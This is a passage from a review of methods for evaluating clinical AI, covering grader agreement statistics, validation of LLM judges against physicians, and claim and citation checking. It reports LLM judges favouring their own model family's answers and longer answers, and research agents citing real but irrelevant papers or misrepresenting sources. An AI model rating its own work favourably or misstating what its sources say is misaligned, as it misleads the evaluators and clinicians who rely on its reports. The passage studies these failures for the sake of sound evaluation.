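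When nearly every output passes, kappa can be low even though the graders almost always agree. Yang and colleagues built an AI patient for medical students to interview, and three experts checked whether each of its 2,350 replies followed the script. At least 99.8% passed, but kappa was about zero because there were almost no failures on which the experts could agree. Evaluators should report raw agreement, kappa and the number of outputs in each category.

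Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of graders, allows missing grades and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Philipp and colleagues also asked the physicians to rate each question as easy, medium or hard, and they counted a disagreement between easy and hard as four times as bad as one between neighbouring levels. Alpha was 0.60 for whether an answer was correct but only 0.21 for difficulty.

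For numerical scores, evaluators usually report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs rather than from the graders. Some versions of the ICC measure whether graders give the same score, while others measure only whether they rank the outputs similarly, so a consistently strict grader does not lower the result.

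The ICC also depends on how much the outputs differ. Xie and colleagues' specialists agreed more about the models' choice of ingredients (0.908) than about the physicians' (0.667). The models ranged from excellent to very bad, and one, BianCang, gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis. Graders can easily agree that such a report is worse than a good one, so the higher ICC doesn't necessarily mean that AI reports are easier to grade.

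### How much extra graders help

Averaging several graders' scores cancels some of their individual error. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the gain. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* graders is:

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one grader's reliability is 0.58, the average of three graders has a reliability of (3 × 0.58) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.58) = 0.81. In Yang and colleagues' study, three experts rated students' interviews with the AI patient on history taking, clinical reasoning, communication and diagnosis. The ICC ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 for one expert and from 0.80 to 0.85 for the average of three, close to the 0.81 to 0.85 that the formula predicts.

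Clinicians' ratings of AI-written advice can be much less reliable to begin with. Narayanswamy and colleagues report the ICC for the average of their four physicians, and applying the formula in reverse gives the reliability of a single physician. In *CDTD-Agent*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 30 senior experts grade diabetes treatment plans, and they report the reliability of a single grader directly.

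| What the graders judged | One grader | Three | Ten | Thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' interviews, least reliable dimension (Yang and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Relevance of health summaries (Narayanswamy and colleagues) | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Harm in health summaries (Narayanswamy and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Diagnosis in diabetes plans (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.045 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

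Three graders are enough for the interviews, but reaching a reliability of 0.80 on harm would take about 23 physicians. This is awkward because harm is usually what evaluators most want to measure. Replacing the general question about harm with specific ones, such as whether the dose suits the patient's kidney function, would probably work better than recruiting 20 more physicians.

The formula assumes graders make independent errors. If they all trained at the same hospital and learned the same outdated rule, averaging their scores will make the result more stable but not more correct.

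A panel's average rating is also steadier than any one member's. In the German study, kappa averaged 0.61 between two physicians but 0.71 between one physician and the consensus of the other nine. Anyone who tests a language model as a grader against a panel's consensus should compare its result with the physician-to-consensus figure.

### Different questions and different graders

In Narayanswamy and colleagues' study, four physicians read the same summaries for every criterion, but their agreement varied so much between criteria that a single overall figure would have hidden the differences. The ICC for their average score was 0.65 for relevance, 0.48 for use of context, 0.42 for harm and 0.39 for personalisation. It was −0.09 for whether the reasoning was justifiable, which amounts to no agreement.

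The choice of graders matters too. In the hip study, five consultants and ten residents or fellows diagnosed each case themselves, then rated the agent's report on a scale of 1 to 5.

| What the physicians rated | Consultants | Residents and fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic precision | 4.39 | 3.51 |
| Recognition of features on scans | 4.52 | 3.61 |
| Logic of the management plan | 4.20 | 3.28 |

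The consultants gave higher scores than the less experienced doctors, which contradicts Long and colleagues' suggestion that the more experienced doctors applied stricter criteria. Both groups gave the usability of the format the same score, 4.60, so the consultants weren't simply generous about everything.

A more likely explanation is that the residents marked down good answers. Consultants diagnosed 94.6% of the cases correctly, the agent 85.1%, and the residents and fellows 73.5%. A resident who has just misdiagnosed a case may well give a low score to a report with the right diagnosis. Long and colleagues could test this by checking whether the residents' low scores cluster in the cases they misdiagnosed. If they do, the lower ratings reflect the graders' mistakes more than the agent's.

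Long and colleagues describe the study's ICCs of 0.79 to 0.84 as good to excellent, but they don't say whether these apply to one grader or to the average of all 15. The gap between the two groups accounts for roughly a third to a half of the variation in scores, so one grader's ICC could hardly exceed about 0.64. The published figures therefore almost certainly describe the average, which would put one grader's reliability at only about 0.20 to 0.26.

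Patients can judge some things that doctors can't, such as whether an explanation made sense to them or made them feel heard. Yang and colleagues cite a study of written communication with cancer patients in which medical reviewers found a chatbot's replies more empathic than physicians' replies, while a panel of patients consistently preferred the physicians'. But evaluators shouldn't ask patients whether the medical content is correct, because ordinary users are poor judges of health reports, as Sapir noted.

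### Noise or a real difference of opinion

Narayanswamy and colleagues attribute their physicians' disagreement to natural variation in medical practice, and suggest that each doctor has their own threshold for calling reasoning justifiable. Their ICC is evidence against a simple version of this explanation, because the type they used would not have fallen just because one physician was stricter and scored every summary a point lower than the others. Either the physicians disagreed about which summaries were better justified, or the summaries were too similar to rank, which is plausible because the same model wrote all of them.

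Zhang and colleagues' study shows how much graders' reliability can depend on how similar the plans are. The same 30 experts graded the same six plans on every dimension. Their single-grader reliability was 0.771 for drug treatment, where the plans' average scores ranged from 1.37 to 4.07. It was only 0.045 for diagnosis, where the averages ranged from 3.70 to 4.33. The experts may have considered most of the diagnoses acceptable, which would leave few differences between the plans for them to agree or disagree about.

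Evaluators can learn more about why graders disagree by giving them some of the same outputs again a few weeks later, without telling them. If doctors can't reproduce their own scores, the disagreement is largely noise, and clearer definitions, practice cases or more graders should reduce it. If each doctor's scores stay the same but the doctors still differ from one another, they probably hold different views. Adding graders will then make the average score more precise, but it won't show which view is right.

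Some disputes between graders have a factual answer. In the case of the 80-year-old woman with the blood clot, the record shows which creatinine result is current, and a grader who accepts the old one is wrong. But competent doctors could disagree about whether she should go home with daily injections or stay in hospital, and a majority vote would wrongly treat that judgment as a matter of fact. It is more informative to report the split, for example that six of ten doctors would accept the plan.

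Written reasons help distinguish these cases. Zhang and colleagues' experts gave the chatbot Doubao the lowest average score for drug treatment, 1.37 out of 5. When two clinicians later checked the three chatbots' plans against eight areas of care, Doubao's adequately addressed five, the most of the three. The experts had not recorded their reasons, so the team could not explain the contradiction. One sentence from each expert about the most serious fault might have been enough to explain it.

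### Thirty experts and one patient

In other respects, Zhang and colleagues' study looks rigorous. Thirty senior experts graded plans from the team's own agent, three general-purpose chatbots and two physicians, without knowing who had written each plan. On drug treatment, the agent averaged 4.07, the physicians about 4 and the chatbots between 1.37 and 1.60. The agent led Doubao, the lowest-scoring chatbot, by 2.70 points (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.05).

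But all the plans were for one patient, and each system wrote only one. The narrow interval shows how precisely the study measured experts' opinion of those particular plans. It provides almost no information about how the agent would do with another patient, or even with the same patient on a second attempt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the study as a single-case pilot whose results apply only to the scenario they tested.

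A simplified formula shows why more experts couldn't have solved the problem. The uncertainty in a system's average score has two parts:

standard error = √(case variance ÷ number of cases + grader variance ÷ total number of gradings)

With only one case, adding experts does not change the first part. Suppose the quality of an agent's reports varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, each grader adds independent error of the same size, and the evaluator can collect 30 gradings.

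| How the evaluator uses 30 gradings | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 case, 30 graders | 0.81 |
| 10 cases, 3 graders each | 0.29 |
| 30 cases, 1 grader each | 0.21 |

Thirty cases with one grader each give the most precise average, but they leave no way to measure agreement or catch a careless grader. Philipp and colleagues' design is a good compromise. The whole panel grades a small shared set to measure how far the graders agree. Two graders then cover each remaining case, and another settles disputes.

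## Using a language model as the grader

If three physicians each grade 100 reports against 20 criteria, they must make 6,000 judgments in total, and they must start again whenever the developer changes the agent. Many evaluators therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output. An LLM judge is cheap and can grade thousands of reports, but its mistakes can make a weak system look good or rank two systems in the wrong order.

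### Setting up the judge

An LLM judge usually receives the task, the agent's output and the rubric, and returns a verdict on each criterion. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. It marked each criterion as met or not met, independently of the others, and gave a reason. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) instructed their judges to mark a criterion as unmet if any part of it failed. This rule matters for compound criteria such as "gives the correct dose and explains why".

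The judge may also need the evidence behind the output. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges without the source document had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, and judges with it scored at least 0.775. A better model didn't make up for the missing document. In the enoxaparin case, a judge given only the report can't detect that the creatinine result is seven months old.

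Language models can give different verdicts on the same output, so evaluators can run the judge several times and take the majority. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are random, the majority of three verdicts is right about 90% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. When a judge compares two outputs, their order can also affect the result. Pombal and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the winner changed.

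Finally, the judge should come from a different model family than the agent, because models tend to favour answers from their own family.

### Checking the judge against physicians

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, suggest starting with 50 to 100 physician-scored responses from a handful of cases. These should include poor, middling and good answers, since good answers alone reveal little about whether the judge can recognise a bad one. At least two physicians should score each response.

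The evaluator then compares the judge with the physicians' consensus, and each physician with the consensus of the others. The second comparison shows how much agreement is realistic, but only if the physicians rated enough of the same cases. In *DischargeBench* (2026), two physicians rated the quality of simulated conversations with patients and had only 20 cases in common. The 95% interval for the correlation between their ratings ran from −0.09 to 0.49, too wide to set a standard for the judge.

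A lenient judge can still have high overall agreement with physicians. *MAM-AI* (2026) tested five candidate judges on 6,853 criteria that physicians had labelled. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them 77% of the time. The study therefore also reports how often each judge caught the criteria that physicians marked as not met.

Results should also be reported separately for each type of criterion, because a judge that counts missing facts well may still be poor at assessing treatment. Bokov and colleagues cite a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of 11 criteria.

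The agreement rate also depends on how agreement is defined. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which evaluates an agent that writes case reports on rare diseases, counted a judge and a clinician as agreeing if their scores were within two points on a 10-point scale. They agreed on factuality in 23 of 30 assessments and on omissions in 26 of 30. With a margin that wide, a judge that gave every report an 8 would agree with any clinician whose scores all fell between 6 and 10.

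### GRAND-ROUNDS: eight judges and five tasks

In September 2026, Buckley and colleagues released GRAND-ROUNDS, a benchmark of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to clinical answers in seven studies. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The team gave eight language models the published rubrics and compared their scores with the physicians' on five tasks:

- listing possible diagnoses for difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*)
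- diagnostic reasoning on the "Landmark" cases, marked on a 19-point rubric
- management decisions on the "Grey Matters" cases
- consultation notes from *NEJM* Healer, a set of teaching cases
- diagnosis of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital

Scores counted as agreeing if they differed by at most one point on the 0–5 scale used for the *NEJM* and emergency cases, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other tasks.

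| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Best of five open models | Physicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* diagnosis | 74% | 83% | 87% | 87% | 92% |
| Landmark reasoning | 28% | 68% | 30% | 55% | 67% |
| Grey Matters management | 84% | 80% | 71% | 74% | 95% |
| Healer notes | 82% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 77% |
| Emergency diagnosis | 91% | 86% | 87% | 90% | 88% |

At least one judge reached the physicians' level on Landmark reasoning, Healer notes and emergency diagnosis, but none did on *NEJM* diagnosis or management. Claude was the best of the eight judges on management and the worst on Landmark reasoning, so a judge's success on one clinical task is weak evidence that it will do well on another.

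The judges' strictness also varied by task. Claude's scores averaged 17 percentage points below the physicians' on *NEJM* diagnosis but four points above on emergency diagnosis. Subtracting a fixed amount for leniency would therefore have moved some of its scores further from the physicians'.

The comparison probably makes the judges look slightly better than they are. Where several physicians had scored an answer, the team compared the judge with their agreed or average score, but compared the physicians with one another. The German study of exam-style questions showed that a physician usually agrees better with a consensus than with another individual physician. Gemini's result on Landmark reasoning also looks weaker by kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Its kappa was 0.80, compared with 0.92 for the physicians.

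Buckley and colleagues then tested a remedy. They took an open model, Qwen3-32B, and fine-tuned it on physician-scored answers from between 2 and 46 cases per task. They used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The resulting judge, PrecepTron, agreed with physicians more often than the original model on every task:

| Task | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron | Physicians with one another |
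|---|---|---|---|
| *NEJM* diagnosis | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Landmark reasoning | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Grey Matters management | 72% | 80% | 95% |
| Healer notes | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Emergency diagnosis | 87% | 91% | 88% |

The team repeated examples with rare scores during training so that PrecepTron couldn't do well just by predicting the most common score. Without this step, kappa on Healer notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although raw agreement barely changed.

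PrecepTron matched or beat the physicians' raw agreement on three tasks, but matched or beat their kappa on only one, *NEJM* diagnosis. On emergency diagnosis, kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 after fine-tuning. Two tasks had few held-out cases, with four for Landmark and three for management.

Even so, PrecepTron reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading, and it is small enough to run inside a hospital, where patient data can stay private. It learned one panel's standards, so it also repeats that panel's mistakes. Reproducing a study's result with it therefore doesn't show that the original physicians were right.

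### A judge that scored above the physicians

Med Evidence Bench, which Zhao and colleagues released in November 2026, has 1,536 Chinese-language items. Each criterion that states a medical claim links to the source passage that supports it. To validate their judge, the team sampled 159 items based on real laboratory reports and had the judge grade one model's answers to them, which produced 1,296 verdicts.

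Three senior physicians independently graded the same answers, and the team compared the judge's grades with their majority vote. The team also compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. This comparison is fairer than the one in GRAND-ROUNDS because both the judge and the physicians were compared with a consensus.

The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on met and unmet criteria. The judge scored 0.930 (95% confidence interval 0.915 to 0.945), and the physicians averaged 0.904 (0.888 to 0.919).

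| Type of criterion | Judge | Physicians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying clinical information | 0.912 | 0.873 |
| Clinical calculation | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Matching evidence to the problem | 0.902 | 0.871 |
| Applying evidence to the patient | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| Clinical recommendation | 0.873 | 0.809 |
| Detecting critical errors | 0.906 | 0.930 |

Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the judge grades better than physicians. The judge led on the two evidence criteria, but the right verdict on those was often unclear. Individual physicians' kappas for applying evidence were only 0.48 to 0.69. Few answers met the criteria for matching evidence, so that estimate is imprecise. The judge may also share biases with the models it grades, and the team didn't validate it on the benchmark's 852 standardised scenarios.

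Scoring against a majority vote also rewards typical opinions. If only one of three physicians notices a problem, that physician scores lower for noticing it, while a judge that misses it scores higher.

The judge did worse than the physicians only on critical errors. The difference is small and uncertain, but these judgments matter most because the benchmark gives no points to an answer that contains a critical error. If the judge misses one, a dangerous answer can get nearly full marks.

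### Healink: when judges and physicians disagree

Healink is a system of several agents that answers patients' follow-up questions after a clinic or hospital visit. In *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it with different underlying models. GPT-4-turbo graded the answers in 400 cases, partly by counting how many points from a physician's original reply each answer included. Sixteen physicians who didn't know the source of the answers scored 85 cases for accuracy and completeness.

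| Model inside Healink | GPT-4-turbo: consistency with the physician's reply (1–10) | Physicians: accuracy plus completeness (0–6) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.02 | 4.93 |
| DeepSeek-Chat v3.2 | 7.33 | 4.74 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 7.05 | 4.78 |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.98 | 4.62 |

GPT-5 ranked first with both the LLM judge and the physicians, but DeepSeek and Doubao swapped places. Guan and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5 led Doubao by 0.97 points with the LLM judge but by only 0.08 on the physicians' completeness score. They suggest that language models give higher scores to exhaustive coverage, while physicians prefer short, practical advice.

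The evidence for this is weak. The lead shrank twelvefold in points but only about fourfold as a share of the scale, because the two scales differ in length. DeepSeek and Doubao were only 0.04 points apart in the physicians' scores. The judge and the physicians also used different questions and graded different numbers of cases, so the rubric could explain the change as easily as the grader. The published figures are also inconsistent. One passage gives GPT-5's lead with the LLM judge as 0.70 points, but the scores imply 0.97. Another names DeepSeek as the leader on consistency with 7.33, although GPT-5 scored 8.02.

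Guan and colleagues call GPT-4-turbo independent of the models it graded, but OpenAI made both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-5. Some of GPT-5's larger lead with the LLM judge could therefore come from a bias toward models from the same developer.

A cleaner test has judges and clinicians apply the same criterion to the same outputs. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and asked whether the models' replies showed appropriate uncertainty. The four judges rated 66% to 84% of 50 replies as appropriately uncertain, while two independent clinicians rated 52% and 70% that way. The judges agreed moderately well with one another (kappa 0.65) but less well (kappa 0.20 to 0.43) with the consensus of three physicians, one of whom was Afrasyab.

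LLM judges can also be stricter than physicians. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, physicians scored the same answers about seven points higher than the judges did. Each judge still agreed with the physicians about as well as it did with the other judges.

### How judge errors distort a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, and it grades two systems with true pass rates of 60% and 90%.

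| True pass rate | Good outputs passed | Bad outputs passed | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.95 × 60% = 57% | 0.20 × 40% = 8% | 65% |
| 90% | 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% | 0.20 × 10% = 2% | 87.5% |

With these error rates, the judge overstates true pass rates below 80% and understates those above it. It makes the weaker system look better than it is and the stronger one look worse, which shrinks a 30-point gap to 22.5 points.

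Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

true pass rate = (reported pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 0.80. For the weaker system, the formula gives (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60, which is the true pass rate.

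In practice, the evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample that both humans and the judge have graded. This adds uncertainty. If *p* is the reported pass rate, *θ* the corrected one, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the standard error is approximately:

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *θ*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of test outputs, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set. With 500 test outputs and 100 calibration outputs of each kind, the 95% interval for the weaker system is about 52% to 68%. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 61% to 69%, a narrower range that misses the true value.

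The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The human labels are correct.
- The judge is better than chance, so sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the sum is close to 1.
- The calibration and test outputs are independent samples, a condition that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states explicitly.
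- The judge makes errors at the same rates on the calibration outputs and on those of every system under test.

The formula also can't recover failures that a judge never reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, describes a judge that flagged no failures in one batch. The study concludes that such a result gives no limit on the true failure rate without human grading.

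### Self-preference

The assumption of equal error rates fails if a judge favours models from its own family. Suppose the judge in the example passes 35% of bad outputs from a related system instead of 20%. If that system's true pass rate is 60%, the judge passes 71% of its outputs, and the standard correction lowers this only to 68%.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference on 620 questions from practising US physicians. Eight models answered every question, then each model ranked all eight answers. The paper compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. This comparison is needed because a high self-ranking can reflect better answers as well as bias. Claude Opus 5 put its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked it first overall.

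On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the models' names didn't prevent it, and revealing them made it slightly smaller. The physician review is incomplete, so the study doesn't show whose rankings were closer to clinical opinion.

Pombal and colleagues found self-preference in criterion-by-criterion grading too. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of more than four points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11. Criteria that deduct points and criteria about emergency referrals were especially vulnerable. The bias was measured against a vote among five LLM judges, not against physicians' judgments. But they also found self-preference on coding tasks where a program could check the answer, so differences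 of opinion can't fully explain it.

Buckley and colleagues, by contrast, found no systematic self-preference in the three commercial judges they tested. The grading format may explain some of the difference, since their judges scored answers against detailed rubrics, while Ansari and colleagues' judges ranked competing answers side by side. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in head-to-head comparisons than in rubric grading.

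Using judges from several families reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Evaluators can also leave out any judge related to the system it is grading. When Afrasyab did this, a different model appeared least overconfident.

### Sensitivity to wording and length

Small changes to a criterion can change what the judge accepts. The report on the 80-year-old woman would probably pass the criterion "adjusts the enoxaparin dose for kidney function", because it calculates her clearance before recommending the wrong dose, but it would fail "recommends 60 mg once a day".

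The rest of the prompt also matters, and it is hard to predict which changes will improve it. When Buckley and colleagues added five physician-scored examples to Qwen3-32B's prompt, its agreement on Healer notes fell from 76% to 67%. An automatic prompt optimiser lowered its agreement on management from 72% to 63%. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, removing the question from the prompt raised the balanced accuracy of judges that weren't given the source document from 0.645 to 0.790, although the study had predicted a drop. Evaluators should therefore finalise the prompt before testing, validate that exact version and report how many verdicts change when they paraphrase the criteria.

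Judges also tend to favour long answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after the team accounted for which model wrote it. Longer answers may be more complete, but the team also cites an experiment in which long responses scored well when paired with unrelated questions.

### Errors that judges share

Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because they often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The number of independent judges that a panel is worth is roughly:

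*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. For this panel, that gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items.

For the same reason, greater agreement among judges, such as OpenBioRQ's frozen checklist produced, doesn't prove that they are accurate. Switching to a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two kinds tended to err in the same places. Both may read the criteria too literally, but the data couldn't separate this cause from others, such as similar training.

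A judge's errors are more serious when the system under test shares them. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected. If an agent and its judge have both learned an outdated dosing rule, the judge will keep approving the wrong dose.

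Giving the judge the current guideline and the patient's record makes this less likely. Evaluators can also test the judge by planting decisive errors in good reports, such as a doubled dose or an old blood result in place of today's. If the judge misses 20 of 50 doubled doses, its specificity for that error is only 60%, however well it agrees with physicians overall.

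## Checking each claim and citation

An evaluator can check much of a report without an answer key by comparing it with the sources it cites and the records the agent read. This reference-free check works for a new patient or an unsettled question, where nobody has written down the right answer.

### Splitting the report into claims

The evaluator first splits the report into atomic claims, usually with a language model. A sentence that gives a drug's benefit and its main side effect contains two claims, and the paper cited at the end may support only one of them. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), which tests question answering from conflicting documents, sensibly requires each claim to be checkable on its own and to keep its dates, quantities, negations and time limits. It also forbids the splitter to add facts.

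The splitter can make mistakes, so its output also needs checking. *DecMetrics* (2025) recombines the pieces and has a model estimate whether they still cover the original sentence. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors reviewed 46 atomic facts drawn from 20 sentences. They were satisfied with the quality, but a sample that small could easily miss a rare fault.

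### Three measures

Once each claim is attached to its citations, the evaluator can calculate three figures:

- *claim precision*: the share of checkable claims that are true, as far as the record and the literature show
- *citation coverage*: the share of checkable claims that carry at least one citation
- *support rate*: the share of cited claims that their sources fully back

Suppose a report makes 40 checkable claims and 36 are true. Thirty of the claims carry a citation, and the cited sources support 24 of those. A developer could truthfully advertise any of four numbers: claim precision of 90% (36 of 40), citation coverage of 75% (30 of 40), a support rate of 80% (24 of 30), or the share of all claims that a reader can confirm from the citations, which is only 60% (24 of 40).

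Partial support complicates the count further. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), Fan, Niu and colleagues tested four commercial research agents on 100 general queries. An LLM judge scored each pair of claim and source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. The paper reports the average score and the share of pairs with full support. Subtracting the average score from that share gives the share with no support.

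| Agent | Full support | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's agent had the largest number of both fully supported and unsupported pairs, while Gemini's had the smallest number of both. These agents date from 2025, but the choice between counting supported pairs and counting unsupported ones would still change a ranking today.

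All three figures also give every claim equal weight, so they can hide a decisive error such as the wrong enoxaparin dose. One remedy is to check the important claims first. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares research reports and looks up outside evidence only for claims that could change the verdict. In a clinical report, these would include the diagnosis, doses, contraindications and the test results behind them.

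### Real papers that don't support the claim

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. Jeong audited OpenBioRQ's agents for both faults. The three agents had produced 4,863 citations, and only 0.7% of them did not resolve to a real record. An LLM judge, GLM-5.1, then compared the title and abstract of each real source with the claim. It classified 15.9% of the citations as pointing to the wrong paper, one that did not support the claim at all. A second judge from another model family, Claude Opus 4.7, put the figure at 10.6%.

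In one answer about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, an agent wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%. The efficacy figure was roughly correct, and the agent named the right trial in its text, but the PubMed number it gave belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The sentence would therefore have passed a check that the claim was true and a check that the citation existed.

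| Agent | Real citations judged | Wrong paper, first judge | Wrong paper, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which produced most of the citations. Weighting the three agents equally would give about 30%. Self-preference doesn't seem to explain the results, since GLM-5.1 rated its own citations worst.

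Language-model judges gave these verdicts, and experts have not confirmed them. People without medical expertise checked a sample and marked fewer citations as "wrong paper" than the judges did. Their agreement with the judges was only fair to moderate (kappa 0.29 and 0.51). But "wrong paper" is a lenient test, since a citation can pass it without fully supporting the claim. The first judge found full support for only 37.4% of the citations and partial support for most of the rest.

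The audit also shows how a faulty checker can distort the result. Jeong's first pass counted temporary database errors as missing papers, which overstated fabrication more than tenfold. Another bug reduced about 11% of extracted claims to bare reference fragments, so the judge had no claim to assess and marked them as unsupported. Jeong corrected both faults before calculating the final figures.

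Checking that a citation exists is weakest as a test when the agent cites from memory. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saqlain (2026) asked two small Gemini models to judge 100 biomedical claims and cite PubMed numbers. Without a search tool, they gave 335 citations, of which 327 existed and three were relevant. One model cited a paper on eyeglasses for children to support a claim about immune signalling. PubMed numbers its records almost consecutively, so an invented number usually belongs to some real paper. Clinical trial registry numbers have far more gaps, which may be why most of GLM-5.1's citations that didn't resolve were trial numbers.

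When the same models could search PubMed, about 67% of their citations were relevant. This was a small pilot, and a relevant paper doesn't necessarily support the claim it is cited for and may even contradict it.

*Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Keplinger and colleagues had five research agents write a dermatology review. Human checkers could identify about 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent, but they found that more than half of its cited statements misrepresented the source in at least one detail.

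### Exact quotes that don't prove the claim

An agent can save the reader a search by quoting the passage it relies on. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well 14 models do this. Each model received the same sections of four heart and diabetes guidelines and 222 synthetic clinical questions, and had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim.

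The study measures four rates. Citation coverage is the share of claim sentences with a citation directly after them. Verbatim compliance is the share of citations whose quote appears in the cited section, apart from small differences in formatting. The claim support rate is the share of claims fully supported by their quote, counting only claims with an exact quote. The certified claim rate is the share of all claims that pass every stage.

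| Model | Claims with an exact quote | Certified claim rate | Certified claims plus those with the missing evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Every quote Claude Opus 5 gave was genuine, but most did not fully support the claim. In one answer, the model advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quote supported the drug, dose and purpose but didn't include when to start. Unsupported details like this accounted for 347 of the 401 cases where a quote fell short. In 40 others, the model stated a recommendation more strongly than the source did. In a few, it extended advice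 to more patients than the source covered or presented an association as a cause.

A judge searched the guideline sections that each model had read and often found the missing evidence there, as the last column shows, so a low certified rate doesn't mean that the model invented the rest. The certified rate measures what a reader can confirm immediately, while the last column comes closer to measuring whether a claim has any basis. Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, so each quote had to support more, but it did worse at every sentence length.

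Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether the quotes were sufficient. It agreed well with two of the study's authors on 70 cases (kappa 0.86 and 0.81). Telling the models to quote evidence for every point helped most of them, but the gap remained.

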